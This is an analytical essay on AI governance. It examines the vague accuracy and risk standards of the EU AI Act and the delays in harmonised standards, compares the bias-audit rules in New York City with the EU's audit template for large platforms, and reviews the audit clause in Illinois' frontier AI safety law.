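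That is a respectable audit format. It specifies the evidence, the order in which the assessor may ask for it, and when the assessor may test directly, without setting any performance figures. The closest match in the product-safety template is module H1.

Delays in standards increase outside scrutiny of biometric systems, which must go through Annex VII when there are no harmonised standards or common specifications. Hiring tools follow Annex VI with or without standards, so a delay only leaves their providers with less guidance for assessing themselves.

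### "Acceptable" risk and "appropriate" accuracy

The outside assessor would matter less if the requirements were precise enough for anyone to check. Article 9 requires a risk-management system that reduces risks until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which is the form a risk threshold takes, but it doesn't say what combination is too high. Article 9 also doesn't say who decides what is acceptable. For a hiring tool, the provider does, subject to later decisions by an authority or a court.

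Medical-device rules leave acceptable risk just as open, but a notified body reviews the maker's criteria before sale for most devices that pose more than a low risk. The AI Act adopted the open wording from these rules but does not require this outside review for most of Annex III.

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. The provider must declare the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use. To see why the drafters didn't set a minimum percentage, suppose that 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 are qualified. Software that rejects everybody is right about 900 people, so it is 90% accurate. A second tool passes 80 of the qualified applicants and wrongly passes 120 others. It is right about 860 people, so it is 86% accurate. A legal minimum of 90% would ban the second tool, even though it finds most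 of the qualified applicants, and allow the software that finds none.

The drafter could instead regulate the share of qualified applicants the tool finds, which is 0% for the first tool and 80% for the second. But if the qualified applicants are 50 men and 50 women, and the second tool finds 45 of the men and 35 of the women, its rate is 90% for men and 70% for women. Whether that gap is tolerable depends on what human recruiters would have done, how much the gap harms the women and how much accuracy an employer should give up to close it. Equality law may forbid the gap, but measuring it cannot settle how much of it the AI Act should accept.

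The EU made that kind of judgement once for lead in toys and put the resulting number in an annex, whereas under the AI Act each provider makes it for its own product.

Article 9 contains a partial remedy. It requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. Because a provider must set its threshold before testing, it cannot lower the threshold to fit the results. It can still choose a low one at the start, and the Act does not require it to publish the threshold.

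### The request for standards

The European Commission asked CEN and its sister body CENELEC to supply the missing detail in May 2023, before the Act had passed. According to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, the request covers ten aspects of AI, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and conformity assessment. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which the two bodies set up in June 2021, is responsible for drafting the standards.

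JTC 21's main draft European standards (marked "prEN") follow the Act's requirements one by one. They include prEN 18228 on risk management; prEN 18229, whose first part covers logging, transparency and human oversight and whose second covers accuracy and robustness; prEN 18283 on bias; and prEN 18284 on datasets. Another, on cybersecurity, was still a draft in July 2026 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18282*, 2026).

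The committee missed its first deadline, in April 2025. The Commission revised the request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. This gave the committee about two months, and it missed the new deadline too.

Part of the trouble was agreeing on what to write. The Joint Research Centre reported that consensus on new work items and their scope was often hard to reach, which strained the committees' decision-making. The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. In October 2025 the standards bodies adopted exceptional measures to finish by the end of 2026. One of these, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, a reference site,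 allowed a draft to go straight to publication after a favourable vote at the public-enquiry stage. This saves time by skipping the second, formal vote that ordinarily provides another check.

The first result was a standard on quality management. JTC 21 circulated it as prEN 18286 in October 2025, according to the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). CEN and CENELEC approved the final version, EN 18286:2026, in June and published it in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives 14 October as the date it became applicable as a harmonised standard, after a Commission decision in the Official Journal. The Parliament's researchers described the other standards as still under development in October.

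EN 18286 was perhaps the least urgent standard for the hiring-tool vendor to receive first. It supports Article 17, which covers how a provider organises itself. In its revised request, the European Commission described the presumption of conformity as applying to Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for the system itself. The vendor can now show that it has a sound procedure for setting accuracy targets, but it still has no harmonised standard for what an appropriate target is.

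### Procedures rather than limits

EN 18286 is a standard for procedures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it covers how an organisation in any sector defines, implements and maintains a quality management system. The consumer body ANEC, in a notice in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, praises it for turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". An assessor can verify that a company has a process for reviewing test results and that the right manager signed the review, but those checks don't establish whether a result of 70% was good enough.

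The other drafts are unlikely to do much better on this point, because the Commission requested standards by requirement rather than by use. A standard on accuracy has to serve vendors of hiring software, exam-marking systems and border-control tools, and a single permissible error rate for all of them would make no sense. Such a standard can specify how to choose a metric, build a test set and report uncertainty. These details matter a great deal, but they don't set a limit on the error rate.

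The European Commission's criteria for reviewing standards are in tension. As the Commission described them to the European Ombudsman, they call for clear requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices, and for reproducible tests that can show compliance objectively. The requirements should also cover the product's design and properties instead of the company's competence or resources. These criteria favour something as exact as the EN 71-3 test for toys. But the Commission also tells standards writers to avoid interpreting the legal requirements, which a committee would be doing if it specified what "acceptable" residual risk means for a hiring tool.

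ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management published in December 2023, already set requirements for how an organisation governs its AI work. A certification body reviews the company's documents, audits its practice and then usually returns each year during the certificate's three-year term. This is an outside audit, which the AI Act does not require for a hiring tool. But the certificate covers the management system, so two companies that follow their procedures could both hold it even if one sells an excellent CV ranker and the other a poor one.

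The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 but rejected it because of "foundational differences" in how the two texts define risk and in the overall objective of their management systems. The international standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which covers missed business goals as well as injured people, while in the Act risk means harm. ISO/IEC 42001 does require companies to assess their systems' effects on individuals and society, so the gap is narrower than the definitions suggest. Still, the Commission was right to be careful, because an applicant's risk of losing a job calls for different safeguards than a company's risk of losing a customer.

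If standards fail, the Commission can adopt common specifications under Article 41, and missed deadlines are one of the grounds for doing so. But the Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning any. It preferred to support JTC 21, perhaps with guidance to fill gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Its reluctance is understandable, because officials writing a common specification on accuracy would face the same question about the hiring tool's 90% and 70%, and the Commission would be responsible for the answer.

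### How late standards moved the law

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected to the delayed standards and to member states' delays in setting up their authorities and assessment arrangements. Its preamble treats these delays as the reason for the new dates.

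Legally, the Act's requirements could have applied without the standards, since the New Approach assumes that an assessor can judge compliance where no standard exists. The postponement is good evidence that this assumption fails when requirements are as open-ended as those in Articles 9 and 15. The voluntary standards had become a practical condition for applying the law, and a date that Parliament and the Council had enacted moved because of a private committee's timetable.

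The Commission originally proposed that the duties begin some months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, with a final date in case that never happened. As A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains, the legislature replaced this mechanism with fixed delays. Fixed dates let companies plan and stop anyone from postponing the law by drafting standards slowly. But the standards on accuracy and risk management may still be incomplete in December 2027, and the legislature would then have to choose again between vague duties and further delay.

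The new date also affects products already on sale, because a high-risk system that reaches the market before the duties start to apply to it is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The amended preamble applies this exemption to the type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit in time can keep selling identical ones. This gives vendors an incentive to launch before December 2027 and then leave the design unchanged, which discourages safety improvements. The harm is limited because software companies rarely leave a design unchanged for long.

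Some of the amendments also moved detail into less binding documents. The Act had empowered the Commission to set a binding template for post-market monitoring plans, which describe how a provider will watch for problems after sale. The Omnibus replaced that power with a duty to publish guidance, including a voluntary template, by September 2027. It also extended a simplified way of meeting the quality-management duty from the smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones, which probably include many sellers of hiring software.

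Not all critics of the Act wanted stricter rules sooner. Raposo, a law professor, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, that the amendments were "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU merely gave itself more time. Whether or not the Act overregulates, the criticism about time is fair, because the postponement left Articles 9 and 15 as open as before.

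### Who gets to decide

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and their standards for the Act will affect non-discrimination and other fundamental rights as well as physical safety. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about the Commission's handling of the standards work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, give access to minutes and working documents, and secure a better balance of interests.

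The argument about balance is hard to settle because the two sides count differently. Euronews (2025) reported the group's finding that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies or consultancies and only 9% represented civil society. The Commission replied by citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Both figures could be roughly right, because they may differ in who answered or in whether a self-employed consultant counts as an independent or as industry. Outsiders can't check, because the committee's platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, and the Commission has no official statistics of its own.

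The Commission also defended industry's role, arguing that turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the result. It rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to standardisation, because they would exclude AI providers from the work. It added that industry is not the only participant. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The EU also funds consumer, environmental and trade-union groups to take part in standardisation, and ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year across all subjects. The Commission acknowledged that these groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

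The European Commission (2025) had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for the content the standards bodies produce "or the way in which they produce it". The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found this hard to reconcile with the *James Elliott* ruling, which relied on the Commission's close monitoring of those bodies. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how companies design and use high-risk AI.

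In its reply, the Commission accepted a duty to monitor the drafting and to check the finished standards against the law. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. But the Commission maintained that it may not interfere in technical content as long as the standard matches the law and the committee followed the right procedure. This division is hard to maintain for a requirement like "appropriate" accuracy, because the choice of metric is technical content and also determines who loses out.

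The Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. It concluded that the Court's 2024 ruling on free access does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, and said that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. This reading of the ruling is plausible, and it means that the public gains a right to read the text only after the committee has made its choices.

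In a statement attached to the Commission's reply, CEN and CENELEC cited their internal rules, which keep working documents within the bodies doing the work. They stressed that every draft goes to a public enquiry, open to all interested parties through their national members. They said that for AI they had gone beyond their usual practice, with a dedicated website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness that had about 500 subscribers. The enquiry does give people a chance to object, but those who can't see the earlier debate have to guess which alternatives the committee rejected and why.

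In April 2026 Anjinho (2026) asked for a meeting to establish whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies. She closed the case on 25 November. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises her decision. She found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and had meaningfully reviewed their work before approval. She still suggested that the Commission use its existing means to encourage more transparent procedures, and the European Ombudsman publicised this on 27 November. Her suggestions put pressure on the Commission but don't oblige CEN or CENELEC to publish anything.

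Other critics doubt that openness would be enough. Galvagna (2023) argued in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, that standards bodies appear to lack the expertise and legitimacy to make decisions about fundamental rights. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* calls for independent and participatory oversight of both the standards and the conformity assessments.

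The institute is right to treat the two together. Galvagna also described JTC 21's work as oriented towards procedure and documentation. If that remains true, the committee will tell the vendor of a hiring tool to choose, justify and record a limit on the gap between men and women, rather than set the limit itself. The committee will then have passed the value judgement on to the company that profits from the product, and under Annex VI no outsider has to review it before sale.

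## Two audit formats already fixed in law: hiring tools in New York City and large platforms in the EU

New York City requires an outside check of hiring software and prescribes the calculation the auditor must perform. The same software can enter the EU market without any outside check. For its largest online platforms, the EU prescribes an audit report template, a level of assurance and three possible opinions, but no common calculation. Auditors have published results under both laws, so the two laws are a fair test of how much a drafter gains by fixing an audit's format.

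### New York's impact ratio

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must post a summary of this "bias audit" on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The audit must test for disparate impact, meaning worse outcomes, intended or not, for people of a particular race, ethnicity or sex, but the statute doesn't say how to measure it.

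The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection supplied the measure in a rule, after two drafts and two public hearings. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The auditor then divides that rate by the rate of the most selected group:

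impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 90 of 300 men and 40 of 200 women, the selection rates are 0.30 and 0.20. The impact ratio for women is 0.20/0.30 = 0.67, meaning women are two-thirds as likely as men to advance. The auditor repeats the calculation for seven racial and ethnic categories and for combinations of race and sex, which makes 23 ratios in the department's worked example. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the omission and still report the group's size and selection rate.

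Many tools give candidates a score instead of passing or rejecting them. For these, the rule replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. This lets the auditor calculate an impact ratio without knowing what score an employer requires, but it can miss disparities in who the employer selects. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The published audit shows an impact ratio of 1.00, which means no disparity. If the employer then interviews only the top 20 scorers, of whom 16 are men and 4 are women, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

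Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call the median unrealistic for this reason and recommend that auditors report disparities across the whole range of scores, which would be a modest amendment to the rule. The ratio is otherwise quite well drafted, because the statute names the concern, the rule specifies a calculation for it, and any competent analyst with the same data should get the same answer.

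### A measurement without a pass mark

Local Law 144 does not require any specific action based on audit results, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of frequently asked questions from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.67 may therefore keep using it. The department's rule includes a hypothetical audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer that published that ratio would comply as fully as one that published a ratio of 1.00.

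Under the federal four-fifths guideline, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, calls this a rule of thumb, so a ratio of 0.67 doesn't prove illegal discrimination, nor does a ratio of 0.85 disprove it. New York adopted the guideline's calculation but not its 80% threshold.

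There was a decent case for leaving out a fixed pass mark, because with groups as small as those in the culture-fit example it would often penalise employers for chance. The 0.33 in that example comes from 3 of 12 Asian women scoring above the median, against 12 of 16 Hispanic men. If three more of the women had scored above it, their ratio would have been 0.67. The department also declined to define a "statistically significant" audit, which would have been one way to deal with the problem.

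But a published ratio can still hurt the employer, because job applicants and the EEOC can use it as evidence under other laws. Wright and colleagues (2024) argue in *Null Compliance* that this gives employers a reason to withhold a bad result. The city can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 a day for later ones, or $547,500 a year in theory, while a federal discrimination suit can cost much more. Wright and colleagues suggest that an improved law could set a minimum ratio, even an "arbitrary and blunt" one. A safe harbour for employers that publish a poor result and then fix the tool might do more to get results published, though it would be harder to draft.

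The lack of a pass mark also leaves auditors with no legal criterion for judging the tool itself, though they can certify that the calculations are correct. Some auditors made up their own criterion. Gerchick and colleagues found one that declared tools to have "passed" various audit standards, in some cases when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that firm reported a failure.

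Lam and colleagues, who have carried out these audits, wrote their own criteria in response to the same gap. These require the employer or vendor to define the tool and the dataset, justify what it counts as a positive outcome, name someone accountable for the risk of bias, and show that it has assessed the wider risks. Justifying the choice of positive outcome helps because a tool's ratio could differ depending on whether "selected" means invited to interview or hired. But the law requires neither the accountable person nor the risk assessment, and Lam and colleagues warn that companies can shop around for an auditor who asks for less.

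### Employers decide whether the law applies

The rule is much less precise about which tools it covers. A tool counts only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the rule, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

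An employer that gives the software's score a weight of 40% and two interviewers 30% each needs an audit, but one that uses the same software and gives the score 30% and the interviewers 35% each doesn't. An applicant can't see the weights, and an employer may not have written any down. The law also leaves out software that searches a bank of CVs for people to approach, because those people haven't applied for a job.

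To find out how many employers were complying, Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers in October and November 2023. The students searched 391 employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages, for up to 30 minutes per employer. After checking the results and emailing employers for corrections, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a hiring tool. The 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

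The study can't show that the 95% of employers without a report broke the law. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, might use one but give it little weight, or might have commissioned an audit and hidden it. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

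The researchers would base coverage on the system's purpose, so that any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking would need an audit, however the employer says it uses the result. The EU AI Act is closer to this, since its trigger for hiring software depends on the provider's intended purpose. Employers who barely look at the score would also have to pay for an audit. That seems justified, because the present test lets an employer avoid a precise measurement by describing its decision-making differently.

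### What the published ratios contain

The discretion over coverage also affects what the ratios mean. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the reports Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but people in the audit industry told researchers in a companion study that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several audit firms also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results. If employers publish mainly good results, the public can learn little about the average tool from the average published ratio.

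Gerchick and colleagues assembled a larger collection of 116 audits, from 44 reports published up to early November 2024, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This need not contradict the earlier study, because an audit can contain more than 20 ratios and a single low one is enough to put it in the 53%.

In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible under the rule's formula because it divides every group's rate by the highest rate. This happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could be the comparison group, for instance when one was very small. They applied the metric differently even though it was about as simple as a regulator could write.

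The data caused more trouble than the formula. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. The rule requires auditors to report the number of these applicants and exclude them from the ratios. The city also forbids auditors to infer an applicant's race or sex, which avoids one source of error but leaves the data incomplete.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the missing people could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants of unknown identity all belonged to that group, its true selection rate would lie between these limits:

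s/(a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(a + x)

In the earlier example, the tool advanced 40 of 200 women. It might also have screened 100 applicants whose sex nobody recorded. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 40/300, or 0.13. If it advanced them all, the rate would be 140/300, or 0.47. With the men's rate still at 0.30, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.44 to 1.56, compared with the published 0.67. Under this assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the ratios in audits that disclosed enough information could have been below 0.8. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%, which still leaves a lot of uncertainty about the published ratios.

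An auditor normally has to use records of real applicants, but may use "test data" if there are too few records for a statistically significant audit. The department set no requirements for test data, to leave room for best practice to develop. About 16% of the reports relied on test data. Some auditors produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, and others used test data that gave every group the same selection rate, so their audits followed the formula but gave no information about the tool.

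### Enforcement by complaint

A city department with inspectors could have corrected some of this. Enforcement began in July 2023, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the accused employer.

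The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving, for example, the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. These were only potential violations, but the gap is too wide for differences of opinion to explain. The companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so the review could not catch employers that had published nothing.

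Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised better handling of complaints, closer reviews and more use of the city's technical staff. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, citing its limited resources, and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That last point is weak, because a department that waits for complaints about tools applicants can't see is unlikely to come across such evidence. (Timko and Schmidt's employer, DCI Consulting Group, sells bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.)

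*Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts more aggressive enforcement by the department under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official who became commissioner early that year. If that enforcement extends to Local Law 144, inspectors could ask employers how they weigh a tool's score, which would close much of the gap between the metric and its coverage without new legislation.

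### The EU's audit template

Platforms can't exempt themselves so easily under the Digital Services Act. Its audit duty applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. The companies count their own users, but the Commission decides whether to designate them. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, challenged its designation and lost in the EU's General Court in September 2025.

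Article 37 requires each designated service to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor assesses whether the service complies with all its duties under the relevant chapter of the Act. These range from narrow duties, such as giving users reasons for removing a post, to very broad ones, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks" to elections, public health or children. The audit also covers any code of conduct the platform has signed, including, since July 2025, the EU's code on disinformation. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer the auditor's questions.

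The Act lists what the report must contain and leaves the method to a delegated act, Delegated Regulation 2024/436, which the Commission adopted in October 2023. Its first annex is a template in which the auditor must set out the audit criteria, procedures, evidence and conclusion for each duty. If something is wrong, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. A second annex is a template for the platform's reply, which is due within a month of the platform receiving the recommendations. The platform must publish the audit report and its reply within three months of receiving the report, though it may remove confidential information.

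The regulation requires "reasonable assurance", a term from financial auditing for a high but not absolute level of confidence. "Limited assurance", in which accountants report only that nothing came to their attention to suggest a problem, is not enough. For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is "positive" if the platform complied, "positive with comments" if it complied but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks about the platform's benchmarks, and "negative" if it did not comply.

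The auditor then combines these conclusions into an overall opinion on the platform's legal duties, and that opinion is negative if any conclusion is negative. A platform that met 49 of 50 duties gets the same overall opinion as one that met none. This rule stops an auditor from hiding a serious failure in a good average, but it makes the overall opinion nearly useless for ranking platforms, so readers have to go through the conclusions duty by duty.

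### Choosing methods by risk

New York City requires every auditor to do the same calculation, whereas the EU regulation has auditors choose their methods after analysing the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion. Lam and colleagues point out that the regulation names three parts of that risk. Inherent risk is the chance that a platform will breach a duty, given the nature of its business, if nothing is done to prevent the breach. Control risk is the chance that the platform's own checks will miss the breach, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests will miss it too.

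Financial auditors often combine the three in a formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose an auditor will accept a 5% chance of missing a serious breach, puts inherent risk at 80%, and thinks the platform's controls would miss half of all breaches. Detection risk can be at most 0.05/(0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%. If the platform had no working controls, the limit would fall to about 6%, and the auditor would have to test a good deal more. The EU regulation uses the three concepts but doesn't set the 5% or say how to estimate the other figures. Accounting auditors have long experience of how often invoices turn out to be wrong, but nobody has a comparable record of how often a video platform misjudges its effect on teenagers' mental health.

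This approach makes sense because the subject ranges from complaint forms to recommendation algorithms, and no single test would suit both. But it also means two competent auditors can take different samples and run different tests while both following the rules. The regulation also requires auditors to state a materiality threshold, the point at which errors become big enough to change the conclusion, but auditors choose the figure themselves.

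### Benchmarks from the platform

The audit criteria also vary between platforms. The Act, for example, requires platforms to deal with notices of illegal content in a "timely" and "diligent" manner but sets no deadline. Under the delegated regulation, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. One platform might aim to decide 95% of notices within a day, and another 80% within three days. Each could meet its own target and receive a positive conclusion for the same duty. The auditor may criticise a lax benchmark, and the "positive with comments" conclusion exists partly for that purpose. However, the auditor has no official figure to compare the benchmark with.

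The first full round of reports appeared in November 2024. The large accounting firms did much of the work. EY audited Google's and Meta's services, and KPMG audited TikTok. X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia used Holistic AI, one of the busiest auditors under New York's law. Negative overall opinions were common, as expected under the one-failure rule. Some auditors declined to reach conclusions on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which was prudent but left readers without an opinion on some of the most contested questions.

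The reports followed the template but differed considerably in how finely they divided up the duties and how much of their testing they explained. Critics objected that auditors largely held platforms to the platforms' own criteria, and that on systemic risks they mostly checked whether an assessment had taken place. Lam and colleagues warned that auditors may be liable for giving false assurance because they have no standard practices to follow. A firm in that position will tend to fall back on checking things it can document, such as whether a committee met and approved a risk assessment.

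Under the Act, a positive audit opinion gives a platform no presumption of conformity, whereas a toy maker gets one by following a harmonised standard. The Commission can still investigate and reach its own view. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches that included shortcomings in its advertising archive and in researchers' access to data. The Commission can therefore correct a bad benchmark eventually by bringing a case, and each decision gives later auditors a firmer basis for their work than the platform's own definition.

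### Comparing one report with another

New York's format was supposed to let a job seeker or a researcher compare tools by a single number. Gerchick and colleagues put all 116 audits into one dataset, which nobody could do with the EU's reports. But they couldn't identify the job the tool was screening for in 62% of the audits, and the city doesn't require employers to disclose it. Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same tool, even if they hire for quite different positions. Reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and the retailer Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to draw on some of the same analyses, so the numbers someone compares across those employers might be the same result reported more than once.

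The EU's format is better for following one platform over time. A reader can find a negative conclusion, the auditor's recommendation and deadline, the platform's reply, and the next year's conclusion on the same duty. New York's law requires no such record, since an employer needn't respond to its ratios or keep an old report online once it has a new one. Some employers overwrote their 2023 audit by posting the 2024 one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues found no successor for 12 of the 25 reports from 2023, and they couldn't tell whether the employers had stopped using the tools or just stopped publishing.

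## What frontier AI audit laws require the auditor to examine

Illinois was the first US state to require audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper (2026) finds it very similar to the frontier AI laws of California and New York, except that those laws require no audit. The audit clause, section 10(d), takes effect in 2028 and applies to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor mainly has to check whether the company did what it said it would do. New York City's audit law gives auditors a calculation and the EU's gives them a report template, but the Illinois law provides neither.

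### The duties under audit

Section 10(d) calls for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", so the auditor checks whether the developer has met the duties in section 10. The main duty is to write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework that describes how the developer approaches ten subjects. These include the capability thresholds it sets for itself, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks from models it uses only internally.

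Section 10 also requires the developer to publish a report with each new frontier model and to send the state regular summaries of its internal-use risk assessments. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Act defines this risk by severity, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

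Section 10(d) refers to "this Section", so duties elsewhere in the Act fall outside the audit. Section 15, for example, gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. An auditor who discovered an unreported incident would have no clear duty under section 10(d) to mention it, unless the company had promised in its own framework to report such incidents. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as covering the developer's compliance with "the Act's obligations", which is broader than the text. The drafters may have intended that broader scope, which the words "this Act" would have made clear. Section 17, which lets developers comply through an equivalent federal law, seems to be written on the assumption that Illinois audits cover incident reporting.

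### Access, and what the developer may restrict

The developer must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. The clause doesn't mention employees, computer systems or the models themselves. An auditor could argue that some interviews and tests are necessary too, but a developer could reply that the word "materials" doesn't cover employees.

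To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, the developer may also forbid the auditor to take notes or to copy or remove documents, and may insist that the auditor work on the developer's premises. Some of these restrictions are sensible, since a leaked security document could help someone steal a model, but the clause does not require them to be proportionate. A ban on notes also conflicts with the same clause's requirement to meet "generally accepted auditing standards", because financial auditors must keep working papers that another experienced auditor could follow.

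Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they note that financial auditors already do this. Illinois has no such rule, but an auditor could probably justify the practice by citing those same accepted standards.

### Seven items and a black pen

The auditor's report must contain:

1. whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10;
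2. any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improving compliance;
3. a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has appointed and empowered senior people to carry out its duties;
4. the names of the people who worked on the audit;
5. the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have;
6. the methodology and the nature of the information reviewed;
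7. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The Act doesn't define "substantially" or "material", and it sets no level of assurance. Suppose a company commits in its framework to running safety tests before every release, but skips them for 2 of 40 releases. Under the Act, one auditor could defensibly report substantial compliance because the company missed only 5% of releases, while another could report a failure because the two untested models were the most capable.

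The assessment of internal controls is the most promising item because it requires the auditor to find out whether the head of safety could stop a release. That is difficult to learn from an organisation chart, so the auditor has a good argument for interviewing staff.

The developer must hire an auditor every year, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit and doesn't specify the period it must cover. The duties to have a framework and to have it audited both begin on 1 January 2028, so there will be little to examine at first, and the first reports could appear much later that year or in 2029.

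Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer chooses the redactions and may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow.

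State officials can ask for the report, but section 10(d) gives them access only "with redactions". The attorney general, who enforces the law, therefore has no clear right under this clause to read more than the public can. If an auditor found that a company was neglecting the security of its model weights, the company could plausibly redact that finding on cybersecurity grounds. This is probably the worst flaw in the clause. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model plus five years, so the attorney general might still obtain it in a lawsuit. The drafters seem to have expected the state to obtain unredacted reports, because another section exempts any in its possession from freedom-of-information requests.

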